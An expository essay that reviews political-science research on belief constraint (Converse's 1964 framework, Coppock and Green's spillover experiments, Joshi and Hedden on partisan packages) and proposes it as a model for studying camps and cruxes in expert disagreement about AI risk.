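# Political belief constraint research as a precedent for analyzing AI risk worldviews

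## What is belief constraint?

Belief constraint is the degree to which knowing a person's opinion on one question helps predict their opinions on others. The political scientist Philip Converse brought the term into the study of public opinion with *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), an essay on how American voters think about politics and how much their thinking differs from that of the politicians they elect. Researchers still use its terms and dispute its conclusions.

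Researchers who study belief constraint try to explain why, in American politics, knowing what someone thinks about taxes helps predict what that person thinks about abortion. Hare (2021), in *Constrained Citizens?*, analyzed Americans' answers to the national election surveys from 1980 to 2016 and found that opinions on social and cultural issues increasingly fell along the same left-right line as opinions on economic policy. The reason is not obvious, since a person could want low taxes and legal abortion, or high taxes and an abortion ban, without contradiction.

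Opinions about artificial intelligence seem to show a similar pattern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. Those who agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" also tended to agree that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Here the connection is easier to see, since a machine that people can switch off is less of a threat. But even though one opinion would support the other, people may have come to hold both for different reasons.

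### Converse's definitions

Converse thought varied use had muddled the word "ideology", so he mostly wrote about "belief systems" instead. A belief system is a set of ideas and attitudes linked by constraint, which means that a person who holds one of them is more likely to hold the others. Constraint has a static and a dynamic meaning, and much of the later argument depends on distinguishing them.

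Static constraint is how well one of a person's opinions predicts their other opinions at a single moment. In Converse's example, an observer who learns that someone opposes expanding Social Security, the federal pension program, will infer that this person is probably a conservative and probably also opposes federal aid to education, a sharply progressive income tax and the nationalization of private industries. Static constraint can be measured with a single survey, and it is a matter of degree because such inferences can be more or less accurate.

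Dynamic constraint is the extent to which a change in one opinion causes changes in others. Converse defined it as the probability that a person who came to see one idea differently (as false, say, or as undesirable) would feel a need to adjust something else to compensate. Strong static constraint does not guarantee strong dynamic constraint. For example, a woman might learn her views on taxes and abortion from the party she grew up with, so that each view predicts the other fairly well. If an economist then talks her out of her view on taxes, she need not reconsider her view on abortion. Coppock and Green (2022) put the share of the American public whose opinions show static constraint at roughly 20 to 40 percent, and add that researchers have paid much less attention to dynamic constraint.

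Some ideas in a belief system are more resistant to change than others, and Converse called this property centrality. He imagined a voter who strongly favors a policy, likes a party, and is pleased that the party backs the policy. If the party then reverses its position and the voter can no longer deny it, the voter has to change their opinion of either the party or the policy. The opinion that changes is the less central one. Centrality can shift over a lifetime, as when a miser comes to value money as an end rather than a means.

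Belief systems also differ in range, or how much they cover. A set of beliefs about the proper way to baptize people may be intricate, but it is narrow. A doctrine that links control of the means of production to the social function of religion and to a theory of art has a very wide range. Converse was mainly interested in wide-ranging systems in which politics is at least somewhat central.

### Where constraint comes from

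In Converse's judgment the sources of constraint are "much less logical in the classical sense than they are ...", and less psychological than social.

Logic constrains some political opinions. For example, nobody can consistently want the government to spend more, collect less and improve its budget balance. But the contradiction bothers only people who think about the three aims together and notice it. Converse reported that Americans who favored more welfare services tended to be more insistent on tax cuts than other people. Because a government can borrow, these two wishes conflict only if the person also wants the budget closer to balance.

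An experiment by William McGuire, which Converse describes, suggests that people may need little prompting to notice contradictions in their beliefs. McGuire scattered the parts of a few syllogisms (all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C) through a long questionnaire for students, without mentioning that any of the items were related. When the students filled in the same questionnaire a week later, their answers were measurably more consistent. Encountering the related ideas at about the same time seems to have been enough. Converse inferred that people who think about politics often will remove more of their contradictions than people who rarely do.

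However, few broad belief systems could rest on such strict logic. Converse thought they were held together psychologically by "crowning postures." These are general values or outlooks, such as a view of what justice requires or of how societies change, from which a person draws many specific opinions. For Social Darwinists, the crowning posture was the survival of the fittest. Someone who starts there can argue against both poor relief and rescuing a failing business, and each conclusion will feel as though it had to follow.

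Converse called such reasoning quasi-logical, citing the variety of belief combinations that people have found compelling. The Shakers, an American religious sect, dressed plainly, practiced celibacy, held property in common and kept out of politics. Unlike the Amish, who are known for avoiding machinery, they prized labor-saving devices and built a forerunner of the washing machine. This variety is a good argument against strict logic as what binds beliefs together. It is less helpful for judging how much a crowning posture binds them by itself, because members of a sect also learn its doctrines from one another.

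The social sources are of two kinds, and one is shared social position. People in the same walk of life have similar interests and information, and may reach the same set of opinions for that reason alone. Converse wrote that if a dispute arose in the Roman Catholic Church over bringing priests closer to the world of the modern worker, one could safely guess that most supporters would come from the lower clergy and that the upper ranks would be indifferent or hostile. In such a case, two opinions correlate because they have a common cause, and neither needs to influence the other. People tend to supply arguments afterward that make the combination look like a matter of principle.

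The other is the diffusion of ideas in ready-made packages, which are sets of positions on different questions that the same people tend to hold together. Converse argued that very few people ever fit many ideas into an apparently logical whole themselves. Everyone else receives the package already assembled and is told that whoever believes one part will naturally believe the next. People drop some of the ideas they receive and object to others. Still, he expected a group of intelligent sympathizers to agree more closely on the specifics after hearing the standard version than if each of them had to work out the implications alone.

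Diffusion works only if the information arrives. Where it does not, Converse expected to find little constraint beyond whatever people's social position supplies.

### What goes with what, and why

People can easily know that two positions go together without knowing why. Converse's example was the idea that Communists are atheists. He supposed that most Americans of his day had absorbed this as a plain fact, like oranges being orange, and he guessed, without running a survey, that no more than a quarter would even try to explain the connection. People rarely understand why two ideas belong together without also knowing that others put them together.

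Placement knowledge is knowing which party or camp holds which position on an issue. It is simple and spreads easily. Understanding the reasons for those positions is more complicated and spreads poorly, but it lets a person guess how a believer will respond to a new situation, while someone with only placement knowledge has to wait for the believer's camp to announce its position.

Suppose one survey respondent has reasoned from a theory of justice to six policy positions, and another has memorized a favorite party's positions on the same six issues. Their answers may be identical, so a high correlation between two opinions doesn't show how much thought respondents gave them.

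Converse's main thesis was about who knows which political positions go together and who also knows why. He expected elites, the people professionally or intensely engaged with a subject, to know both. In the mass public, meaning everyone else, he expected knowledge of the reasons to fade first, and then much of the knowledge of which positions go together, leaving many small clusters of ideas with little constraint between them. A legislator known for cutting taxes and balancing budgets will probably oppose new welfare programs, but a citizen who voted for this legislator out of enthusiasm for the tax cuts may not. Converse thought that historians and commentators constantly made the mistake of assuming such voters shared the legislator's other positions, because they spent their time talking to people like themselves.

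### How voters explained themselves in 1956

Converse's first evidence came from long interviews during the 1956 presidential campaign. Interviewers asked a national sample what they liked and disliked about the Democrats, the Republicans and the two candidates, Dwight Eisenhower and Adlai Stevenson, and wrote down the answers in people's own words. Converse sorted the respondents into five "levels of conceptualization" by the kind of idea they used to judge parties and candidates.

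Only about 2.5 percent were what he called ideologues, people who actively relied on some abstract yardstick. In practice this was nearly always the scale from liberal to conservative, though the coding did not require it. Another 9 percent, the near-ideologues, mentioned such a yardstick but did not rely on it much, or used its terms in ways that made their understanding doubtful. The largest group, 42 percent, judged the parties by what they would do for particular kinds of people, saying for instance that farm prices would be better under the Republicans. A further 24 percent credited or blamed a party for the general state of the times, such as war or prosperity, or cared about one narrow policy. The remaining 22.5 percent said nothing about policy. Some were loyal to a party but admitted they had no idea what it stood for.

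One man in Converse's sample called himself a strong Socialist because, he said, Socialists stood for the working man against the rich and he was a working man. But when asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, he felt strongly that it should. His belief system was tightly constrained but covered little more than Socialists, workers and the rich. Converse suspected that he would have answered differently if the question had mentioned what good Socialists were supposed to think.

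Sorting free answers into levels takes judgment. Political information, education and involvement all declined steadily from the top level to the bottom, which suggests that the ranking captured something real. But Wattenberg (2019), in *The Changing Nature of Mass Belief Systems*, applied the method to more recent interviews and found ideologues and near-ideologues hard to tell apart. Many other people fitted neither description well because they discussed one concrete policy after another and never used an abstract term. For example, a nurse interviewed during the 2016 presidential campaign liked Republican views on military spending and Democratic views on health care and abortion, and placed herself exactly in the middle of the left-right scale.

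Wattenberg calls people who take at least three distinct policy positions in this way "policy ideologues", and finds that they know as much about politics as people who talk about liberalism and conservatism. Together, the two groups now make up a far larger share of the electorate than ideologues did in 1956. A more generous counting rule explains part of the increase, but perhaps not a large part, because Wattenberg had read the 1956 interviews years earlier and remembered policy ideologues as rare.

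### Candidates and voters in 1958

Converse put his argument in terms of constraint because he took seriously the objection that all this measures only eloquence. Ordinary voters might have well-organized opinions but lack the vocabulary to describe the organization. If so, the organization should appear in the pattern of their answers to specific questions, however inarticulate they are.

Converse compared candidates for Congress in 1958 with a cross-section of that year's electorate. Both groups answered questions on four domestic issues (jobs, aid to schools, housing, and fair treatment of Black Americans in employment) and three foreign ones (economic aid, military commitments abroad, and isolationism). He calculated how strongly the answers to each pair of questions correlated.

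A correlation coefficient measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how well people's positions on one question line up with their positions on another. Near 1, people who rank high on one question almost always rank high on the other. Near 0, knowing someone's position on one doesn't help predict their position on the other. A negative coefficient means that people who rank high on one tend to rank low on the other. Converse used a version suited to ranked answers and averaged the results, ignoring their signs.

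| Average coefficient | Candidates for Congress | Electorate |
|---|---|---|
| Between domestic issues | .53 | .23 |
| Between foreign issues | .37 | .23 |
| Between a domestic and a foreign issue | .25 | .11 |
| Between an issue and party preference | .39 | .11 |

The candidates' opinions correlated more strongly between domestic and foreign policy (.25) than the voters' opinions did within either field (.23). An observer could infer a good deal about a candidate's positions from party preference, but very little about a voter's. The voter sample also included the educated and politically active minority, whose answers presumably accounted for some of the correlation among voters' opinions.

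The direction of the links also differed. Candidates who favored federal aid to schools also tended to favor an active role for the United States abroad, with a coefficient of .35. Both positions counted as liberal at the time. Among voters the coefficient was −.17, so someone who used the politicians' pattern to predict voters' views would have done worse than someone who assumed no connection.

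Converse conceded that an average of these coefficients has little statistical meaning and offered it as a rough summary. Voters and candidates also answered differently worded questions. On jobs, voters reacted to a statement that the government in Washington ought to see that everyone who wants work can find it. Candidates instead chose between federal programs such as public works and leaving the matter to private industry or to state and local government. Such explicit choices may well draw more consistent answers. Measurement error, the random noise in survey answers that makes opinions look less connected than they are, would also lower the voters' figures, though researchers still dispute by how much. Even so, a gap this wide on nearly every comparison is hard to explain by wording alone.

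The figures also date from the 1950s. Hare's statistical model estimates how sharply answers on each issue separate people on the left from people on the right, and allows the estimate to change over time. From 1980 to 2016, answers increasingly fit a single left-right dimension, both among voters who knew little about politics and among those who knew a lot. This makes packages hard to explain by logic alone, because any logical relation between taxes and abortion was the same in 2016 as in 1980.

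### Camps and cruxes in the debate about AI

Disagreement about the danger of advanced AI also covers several questions: when, if ever, AI will outdo people at most intellectual work; whether such systems will have goals of their own or remain tools; whether people will be able to control them, for example by switching them off; and how likely a catastrophe is, up to and including human extinction. Field's survey had a statement on each, beginning with whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is too far away to worry about. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The answer to one question does not determine the answers to the others. For example, a person could expect AGI within five years and think it harmless.

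An AI risk camp is a group of people who tend to give the same answers to several of these questions. The Forecasting Research Institute already uses the word in its *adversarial-collab* data file, which sorts participants in a 2023 forecasting project into a skeptical or concerned "Camp". The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) explains that the organizers recruited 11 people for each side because the two sides disagreed strongly about the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. At the end of the project, the median estimate was 20 percent in the concerned group and 0.12 percent in the skeptical group. Since the organizers picked people for their answers to this question, the gap alone is not evidence of camps in the wider sense. Answers to other questions would also have to correlate, as some did in Field's survey.

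People who argue about AI risk often look for cruxes. The term comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, and Duncan Sabien explained it in CFAR's *Double Crux* (2017). A belief B is a crux for a belief A if learning that B is false would be enough to make someone give up A. For example, someone may think schools should require uniforms because uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes. Their belief that uniforms have this effect is a crux if learning that it is false would be enough to make them stop supporting the policy.

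The Forecasting Research Institute defined a crux more loosely and practically, as a question that would be expected to move people's estimates the most, usually one that can be answered by 2030. Applied to AI, a crux is a question whose answer would change a person's overall estimate of the risk.

In Converse's terms, a camp is a pattern of static constraint, and a crux is a claim about dynamic constraint. Researchers can find camps in a survey without finding any cruxes. For example, two camps may differ on whether AI will have its own goals, but a skeptic who changed their mind on that question might still think catastrophe unlikely for some other reason.

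Asking people to name their cruxes may not settle it either. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict which questions their own forecasts of basketball games and world events would depend on. The models' predictions matched the points on which the forecasts actually differed less often than a random reshuffling of the same items would. People may be better at identifying their own cruxes. The direct test is to change someone's answer to the supposed crux and see whether their estimate of risk changes too.

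## Does logic hold political packages together?

The clearest logical tie in politics is budget arithmetic, which rules out wanting more spending, less revenue and a better balance all at once. A person can want each of the three to rise or fall, which makes eight combinations, but arithmetic excludes only two of them, this one and its opposite, in which spending falls, revenue rises and the balance worsens. A socialist and a libertarian can therefore both easily hold consistent views on the budget.

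Even so, people may not see the connection. Americans who favored more welfare services were also more insistent on tax cuts, even though the question, as Converse quotes it, was about cutting taxes "even if it means putting off some important things that need to be done." Some of them may have wanted to put off other things, such as roads or weapons, which would not be a contradiction. But the budget arithmetic gives no reason to expect the two preferences to go together.

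McGuire's experiment gives more support to the idea that logic holds beliefs together. He scattered syllogisms through a questionnaire, and people's answers were more consistent a week later. But syllogisms are an unusually favorable case. Anyone who accepts that all A are B and that all B are C has only one consistent answer to whether all A are C, and the questionnaire supplied all three statements. Political issues rarely come in this form. A voter who decides that the government wastes money on railways needs further premises to reach a conclusion about veterans' hospitals, for instance that the people who run the hospitals are equally wasteful.

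Converse inferred from the experiment that merely thinking about a subject draws more ideas into one belief system. If packages form this way, people who think about politics constantly should revise their other opinions when one changes. Converse had no direct evidence on whether they do. Testing this directly requires changing a single opinion and observing whether the others change.

### Tracing a change from one opinion to another

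In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, Coppock and Green began by working out what such a test could show. Their causal model has four parts: a message that bears directly on issue A but not on issue B, people's opinions on A, their opinions on B, and their belief system. A survey can measure the opinions, but nobody observes the belief system, which might be a full ideology or something as narrow as a concern for small businesses.

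Researchers assign the message at random, so nothing else in the model influences who receives it. The belief system may influence both opinions or neither, but the opinions do not influence it. The opinion on A may influence the opinion on B, but not the other way around. These assumptions leave six possible causal arrows. The two arrows from the belief system to the opinions must be present or absent together, so the model has 2⁵ = 32 possible versions.

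Coppock and Green call opinions dynamically constrained if a message changes them through the belief system. Suppose an article about failures in veterans' hospitals lowers a reader's general faith in government, which then changes their views on both hospitals and railways. An experiment would find that opinions on both issues moved. If only the opinion on hospitals moves, just three of the 32 versions fit, and the article doesn't work through the belief system in any of them. One of the three has static constraint without dynamic constraint, because the belief system shapes both opinions, so they correlate, but the article doesn't change the belief system.

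The test is more informative when opinions on B do not move than when they do, as long as opposite reactions among different readers are not canceling out in the average. If opinions on B do move, researchers cannot be sure why, since the article may have changed those opinions directly. The model is not specific to politics and would apply equally to beliefs about AI risk.

### Four op-eds

Coppock and Green's first study used four op-eds from *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal*, *USA Today* and *Newsweek*. Each argued for a libertarian position: less public subsidy for transport such as Amtrak (the national passenger railway), a flat income tax, less government provision of veterans' health care, or lighter regulation of Wall Street. Each participant read one op-ed or none, then answered 16 questions, four on each subject.

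The experiment used three samples. Two were of ordinary Americans from the online survey platforms MTurk and Lucid. The third was an "elite" sample of congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and people in finance. Of the elite participants, 97 percent said they read the news at least daily, and 71 percent had a graduate degree.

| | MTurk | Elite | Lucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,001 | 2,181 | 2,524 |
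| Average correlation between answers on the same subject | .30 | .39 | .12 |
| Average correlation between answers on different subjects | .06 | .22 | .00 |
| Average effect of an op-ed on its own subject | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.245 |
| Average effect of an op-ed on other subjects | 0.004 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Spillover as a percentage of the direct effect | 0.8 | 6.4 | −9.4 |
| 95 percent interval for that percentage | −8.1 to 8.7 | −25.7 to 26.2 | −24 to 5 |

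The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Spillover is the effect of a message on opinions about an issue it does not mention.

Across the three samples, Coppock and Green tested 48 direct effects of the op-eds, on answers about their own subjects. Of these, 39 were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce an effect so large. They also tested 144 spillover effects, on answers about other subjects. Nine were significant, and chance alone would produce about seven. After correction for the number of tests, 35 of the direct effects and none of the spillover effects remained significant. Pooling the samples, they estimated spillover at 1.4 percent of the direct effect, with a 95 percent interval from −8 to 6 percent.

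Coppock and Green interviewed their participants again after 10 days and after a month, so these readers had more time to work out the implications than McGuire's students, who had a week. The op-eds' effects on the subjects they discussed had shrunk but were still there after a month, and opinions on the other subjects had still not moved.

This is strong evidence that the op-eds had little or no influence beyond their subjects among ordinary Americans. It is weaker evidence about what holds packages together, because the two ordinary samples hardly had a package, with answers on different subjects correlating at .06 in one and .00 in the other. Coppock and Green reply, correctly, that static and dynamic constraint need not go together. A message that made everyone equally more libertarian on two issues would move opinions on both without changing the correlation between them. But explaining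 why politicians' views on taxes and regulation correlate requires studying people whose views on those issues are correlated.

The elite sample matters most for that purpose, but its estimate is the least precise. The op-eds changed elite opinions on the subjects they covered only about half as much as they changed opinions on MTurk, which left less change to trace to other issues. The interval runs from −25.7 to 26.2 percent, so the data are compatible with no spillover or with spillover a quarter as large as the direct effect.

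A quarter might be about what careful reasoning would produce. All of the op-eds criticized government waste or interference in markets, which makes the absence of spillover more surprising, but none of them entailed another. A reader who learns that tens of thousands of veterans have waited three months for a doctor has learned a lot about one agency and a little about government in general. It would be odd if this increased their support for deregulating banks as much as it changed their views on veterans' care. The result counts against the idea that a general view of government carries every change in opinion from one issue to the next, but it doesn't show that people were reasoning badly.

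### Closer connections

In their second study, Coppock and Green chose more obviously connected issues. They asked 1,087 people whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. For a random half, the question referred to employers "who have deeply held religious convictions." Everyone then answered questions about excusing local officials from issuing marriage licenses to same-sex couples, banning same-sex marriage by constitutional amendment, letting football coaches at public schools lead prayers, and requiring daily prayer in public schools. Answers to these questions and the one about employers correlated at between .3 and .7, so these opinions did form a package.

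Mentioning religious convictions raised agreement by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.41 points when Coppock and Green repeated the study with nearly 3,000 people. Across both rounds, only one of the eight effects on the other questions was statistically significant, and it was opposite to the expected direction. In the repeat, participants who had read about religious employers were 3.8 percentage points less willing to excuse the officials.

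There are two reasons for caution. First, even in the larger repeat, the margin of error on the same-sex marriage question is wide enough to allow for spillover of about half the direct effect. Second, the two groups answered different questions about employers. Someone who already thought that a devout baker may turn away a gay applicant but a supermarket may not would agree with one version and disagree with the other without changing their mind, so there would be no change to spill over. Coppock and Green treat the wording as a way to bring religious objections to mind, and it may well have done so. If it did, people applied the objection to employers but not to town clerks a moment later.

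The third study has no such problem, because it changed a belief about a fact. Kris-Stella Trump and Ariel White (2018) showed people a graph of rising income inequality in the United States. For some people, the vertical axis ran from 0 to 100, which made the increase look small, while for others it was fitted closely to the data, which made the increase look dramatic. Trump and White then measured how fair people thought the economic system was. Coppock and Green later reanalyzed this experiment and ran it again.

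The dramatic graph made people more likely to believe that inequality had increased, by 26 percentage points in the original study and 23 points in the replication. Belief that the system is fair fell by 0.18 standard deviations in the original and 0.07 in the replication, but neither drop was statistically significant. Coppock and Green conclude that few people have dynamically constrained opinions on this subject.

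These results can be read less negatively. Both drops are in the expected direction, and they are averages over everyone, including the roughly three-quarters of people whose belief about inequality the graph did not change. If the graph affected views of fairness only by changing that belief, the whole drop must have come from the remaining quarter. Their average drop would be about 0.7 units in the original and 0.3 in the repeat, which is not small, though the uncertainty grows in the same proportion. Again, the connection is weaker than entailment, since a person can believe both that inequality has risen and that the rich earned their money.

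Coppock and Green raise a further problem with all of these experiments. The people who change their minds after one op-ed may be those whose opinions are least connected. Someone whose view of the flat tax is part of a whole philosophy of government has more to give up and may resist more. If so, the experiments measure spillover among the people who show the least of it. Their partial answer is that the inequality graph changed many people's minds and still had little effect on their other opinions. They suggest trying to persuade the same people repeatedly until nearly everyone has changed their mind at least once. Until somebody does this, the experiments reveal little about the most committed members of any camp.

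### Telling people they are inconsistent

If a change in one opinion does not spread to others by itself, it is puzzling that elite opinions correlate at all. Coppock and Green ran a small experiment to explore one explanation. They asked people whether they generally preferred a smaller government with fewer services or a larger one with more, and then whether federal spending on education should rise, fall or stay the same. In one sample 30 percent gave conflicting answers, and in the other 24 percent did. Most of these people wanted a smaller government but more spending on education.

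Coppock and Green told a random half of this group that they had noticed the mismatch, and asked about education again "just to check." Then they asked everyone in the group about five other areas: Social Security, Medicare, health care for low-income families, defense and foreign aid. They averaged the answers on a scale from −1 (cut all five) to 1 (increase all five).

Among people who preferred small government, the reminder lowered the average by 0.17 from 0.32 in one sample and by 0.15 from 0.23 in the other. This removed more than half of the apparent inconsistency, though the group still wanted slightly more spending overall. Among people who preferred large government, the estimated effects were also in the direction of greater consistency, but with only 26 such people in one sample and 111 in the other, they are indistinguishable from zero.

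People can make their opinions more consistent when someone points out a mismatch, and they also adjust their views on issues nobody had challenged them on. But it is unclear whether logic explains these changes. Someone can want a smaller government and better-funded schools without contradiction, since other departments could shrink. People who heard that the researchers had noticed a problem may also have given the answers they thought the researchers would find consistent.

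Coppock and Green suspect that politicians are constantly under this kind of pressure, because party leaders, interest groups and commentators rebuke them when they stray. This would explain why elites' opinions are correlated even without spontaneous adjustment. It remains a guess, because they tested the reminder on ordinary survey participants, not on their elite sample. The explanation would also make consistency partly social, because someone has to decide which combinations of opinions deserve a rebuke.

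### Where opinions do move together

Other experiments have mostly produced similar results, and Coppock and Green describe several. Hopkins and Mummolo (2017) found that senators' arguments against wasteful spending in one area usually changed people's spending preferences only in that area. Peyton (2020) changed people's trust in government without changing their views on redistribution. Finseraas and Kotsadam (2017) found that contact with immigrants reduced negative stereotypes but did not change opinions on immigration policy or on immigrants' welfare benefits.

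The exception Coppock and Green mention is an experiment by Broockman and Kalla (2016), in which canvassers went door to door and talked with voters about transgender rights. The conversations changed opinions on transgender policy and also on gay rights. This is spillover between issues, and it came from a conversation rather than a short text. But the two issues are closely related, and by Coppock and Green's own reasoning it is hard to tell how the effect spread from one to the other. A conversation about prejudice may affect opinions on gay rights directly, rather than through a wider belief system.

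Researchers can look for spillover outside experiments by interviewing the same people repeatedly and checking whether an unusual shift in one opinion tends to come before a shift in another. Recent estimates from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, cover party and ideological identification along with opinions on immigrants and on military, welfare and environmental spending. Shifts in these attitudes influenced one another weakly and faded quickly, losing half their size in about a month or less. Party identification had the most influence, especially on whether people called themselves liberal or conservative. The issue opinions had small effects on each other. These estimates depend on the assumption that no outside shock hits two opinions at once. If a news story changes one opinion immediately and another a month later, the method will count the second change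 as spillover from the first.

The evidence for logical order is better within a single issue. *Abortion Policy Preferences Are Structured, Stable, and Consequential* (Hernandez, Lockhart and colleagues, 2025) used a panel dataset of 130,000 to study Americans' views on abortion. People's reasons for and against it fitted together logically, and their preferences were more stable over time than standard measures of personality traits. Preferences expressed before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* also predicted how people's voting intentions changed between 2020 and 2024. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary people have no real opinions, or just adopt the view of whichever candidate they already support.

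The op-ed experiment is consistent with this. An op-ed usually changed answers to several questions on its own subject, so people did apply its argument across questions as long as the subject stayed the same. But a person can have coherent views on both abortion and taxes without either view bearing on the other. Logic may help a good deal to organize opinions about abortion and still explain almost nothing about why opponents of abortion also tend to want fewer regulations on business.

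### If the issues are independent

Some philosophers think that people who hold a complete package of political views should worry about the lack of a logical connection between those views. Joshi (2020), in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, lists nine American disputes: abortion, carbon taxes, illegal immigration, same-sex marriage, the minimum wage, gun control, affirmative action, police treatment of African Americans, and business regulation. A position on one does not seem to require a position on the others. Yet in a survey of 406 people that Joshi cites, support for a higher minimum wage correlated at .44 with the view that the police target African Americans unfairly, and a single left-right dimension accounted for 44 percent of the variation in answers to all nine questions.

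A partisan who is confident in all nine of her side's positions must think that her side is very reliable on these questions and that the other side, which gives the opposite answers, is wrong nearly every time. Ignorance alone would not make a group wrong this often. Laypeople guessing on a difficult physics quiz with two possible answers to each question would get about half right, and their mistakes would be scattered. To be wrong on nearly everything, a group needs what Joshi calls anti-reliability, a tendency to choose the false answer. Joshi finds it hard to think of a realistic way for millions of people to acquire such a tendency on unrelated subjects. It is more plausible that both sides got their packages by some process that does not track the truth. The partisan should therefore become less confident, or look for evidence that might change some of her views.

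Joshi allows that one basic error can produce many others. An engineer who has the wrong figure for the moon's gravity will get every landing calculation wrong. If one principle lay behind all nine positions, a single error about it could make the other side wrong on all nine. The special problem would then disappear, but only because the issues were not independent after all.

Joshi looks for a principle that would tie each side's positions together. One candidate on the left is that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. A person could hold this view and still oppose the minimum wage because they think it prices unskilled workers out of jobs, or oppose affirmative action because they think it harms the students it is supposed to help. Researchers dispute both claims, and each needs its own evidence. On the right, a preference for small government does not explain support for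 border security or abortion restrictions. This part of the argument seems to me the most useful for understanding packages, even for readers who do not care whether partisans are rational.

Getting from a general value to a particular policy nearly always requires a factual claim, and people who share the value can disagree about that claim.

The obvious reply is that one side may be more reliable, and Joshi considers several versions of it. Lower intelligence on the other side would not be enough, because it should produce scattered mistakes rather than consistent ones. Distrust of experts might produce consistent mistakes, but it doesn't divide the sides neatly. Conservatives are more skeptical of climate science, but their views on economic policy are often closer to those of economists. Joshi thinks the most promising version is that one side is misled by its moral intuitions, though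 either side can make this accusation against the other.

Hedden argues in *The Rational Partisan* that the other side need not be anti-reliable. Liberals and conservatives agree on a vast number of questions, such as whether slavery should be illegal, but these drop out of political debate because nobody disputes them. Suppose two camps agree on 90 questions out of 100 and are right about all of them. If one camp is also right about the other 10, its opponents are wrong about those 10 but still right about 90 percent of the questions, so they may have no general tendency toward error.

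To explain why the people who are wrong would all be wrong in the same way, Hedden proposes that they copied someone. In his model, some people think independently and have a better than even chance of being right on each question, while others adopt all the answers of a randomly chosen opinion leader. If each independent thinker has a 60 percent chance of being right on each of 10 questions, the chance of being right on all 10 is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. Any other particular set of answers is even less likely, so the most common set among independent thinkers will be the true one. Each leader's followers form another cluster around that leader's beliefs. A person at the center of one of two clusters who can't tell which is which has about a 50 percent chance of being right about everything. Learning that one belongs to a cluster should therefore raise one's confidence in the whole package.

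The disagreement with Joshi is narrower than it seems. In the same example, confidence in each *disputed* answer should fall from 60 percent to about 50, unless the person has other evidence, such as good arguments on the issue itself. The cluster of independent thinkers would also be tiny, since only 6 in 1,000 would get all 10 answers right, compared with 4 in 1,000 for any given set with one mistake. For a fifth of them to get all 10 right, each would need to be right about 85 percent of the time. Hedden accepts that the model is unrealistic in many ways and that the true cluster need not be one of the two main parties. The parties have also changed their positions over time, which is some reason to doubt that either party's supporters reached their views by independent thought.

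Even in Hedden's model, which was built to defend partisans, copying holds the packages together. Hedden assumes that the questions are unrelated, so an independent thinker's answer to one doesn't help predict the same person's answer to another. The correlations between issues come from the followers.

Copying political positions can be reasonable. In Hedden's model, followers are right as often as everyone else. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024) proposes that people trust their own side more because they infer that it is more likely to be right. A voter who has thought hard about abortion and agrees with one party's position has some reason to trust that party on banking regulation, which she has not thought about. She can end up with a full package of unrelated positions while trying to believe what is true.

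## Do shared values or personality hold them together?

Converse thought that general values, which he called "crowning postures," could connect opinions that have no logical connection. Someone who cares a lot about equality may want both a higher minimum wage and stricter oversight of the police. Neither position is an argument for the other, but concern for equality makes both more likely. Some psychologists make a similar argument about personality. Being easily alarmed, for example, might lead someone to favor both long prison sentences and a large army.

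The value doesn't have to entail either policy, and Joshi showed that it rarely does. Suppose half the population are egalitarians, and 60 percent of them support each of two policies, compared with 40 percent of everyone else. Support for the two policies will then correlate even if nobody connects them.

The correlation will be small, though. If a value is the only thing linking two opinions, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with the value. In the example, each policy correlates with egalitarianism at .2, so the policies correlate with each other at only .04. To produce the correlation of .44 that Joshi cites between views on the minimum wage and on the police, a single value would have to correlate at about .66 with both. Several values could produce it together, but only if each one moves both opinions in the same political direction. A value that makes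 people more left-wing on one issue and more right-wing on the other would partly cancel the effect of the others.

### Core beliefs and hierarchies

Feldman (1988), in *Structure and Consistency in Public Opinion*, proposed that core beliefs and values organize the political opinions of people who have no elaborate ideology. The candidates were belief in equality, economic individualism (the belief that people who work hard get ahead) and support for free enterprise. Feldman had already tried out questions on all three in a national survey, in which 314 people agreed or disagreed with statements such as "Hard work offers little guarantee of success" (Feldman 1983, *Report on Values in the 1983 Pilot Study*).

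Feldman used the three beliefs to predict 22 measures of policy opinion, controlling for party, ideology, income, education, gender and race. Belief in equality was a statistically significant predictor of 16, including opinions on health spending, job guarantees and aid to minorities. Economic individualism predicted five, mostly on economic policy and redistribution. Support for free enterprise predicted none, which is surprising because several of the measures were about how much the government should do.

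Egalitarianism had modest effects on opinion. On most single issues where the effect was significant, a difference of one standard deviation in egalitarianism went with a difference of .12 to .28 standard deviations in opinion. The effects were larger, at about .4, on three measures of how much effort the government should devote to various goals. But people tended to rate all the goals alike, and agreeing was the egalitarian answer to every equality statement in Feldman's final scale. Someone who responds favorably to whatever a survey proposes would therefore score high on both egalitarianism and support for government effort.

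Belief in equality had an effect of .28 on support for health spending and .26 on support for spending to help Black Americans. By the product rule, it would produce a correlation of roughly .07 between the two opinions. The true figure is probably higher, since the equality questions were a noisy measure. Controlling for ideology also removes some of the influence of equality from the estimate if people call themselves liberals partly because they are egalitarians. Still, equality alone would leave most of the correlation between strongly correlated opinions unexplained.

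*A Hierarchical Model of Attitude Constraint* (1985), by Mark Peffley and Jon Hurwitz, arranges beliefs in levels from general to specific. Converse had mostly looked for horizontal constraint, between one policy opinion and another, whereas Peffley and Hurwitz looked for vertical constraint, between a specific opinion and the more abstract belief above it. A person whose opinions seem unrelated to one another may have derived each from a different general belief.

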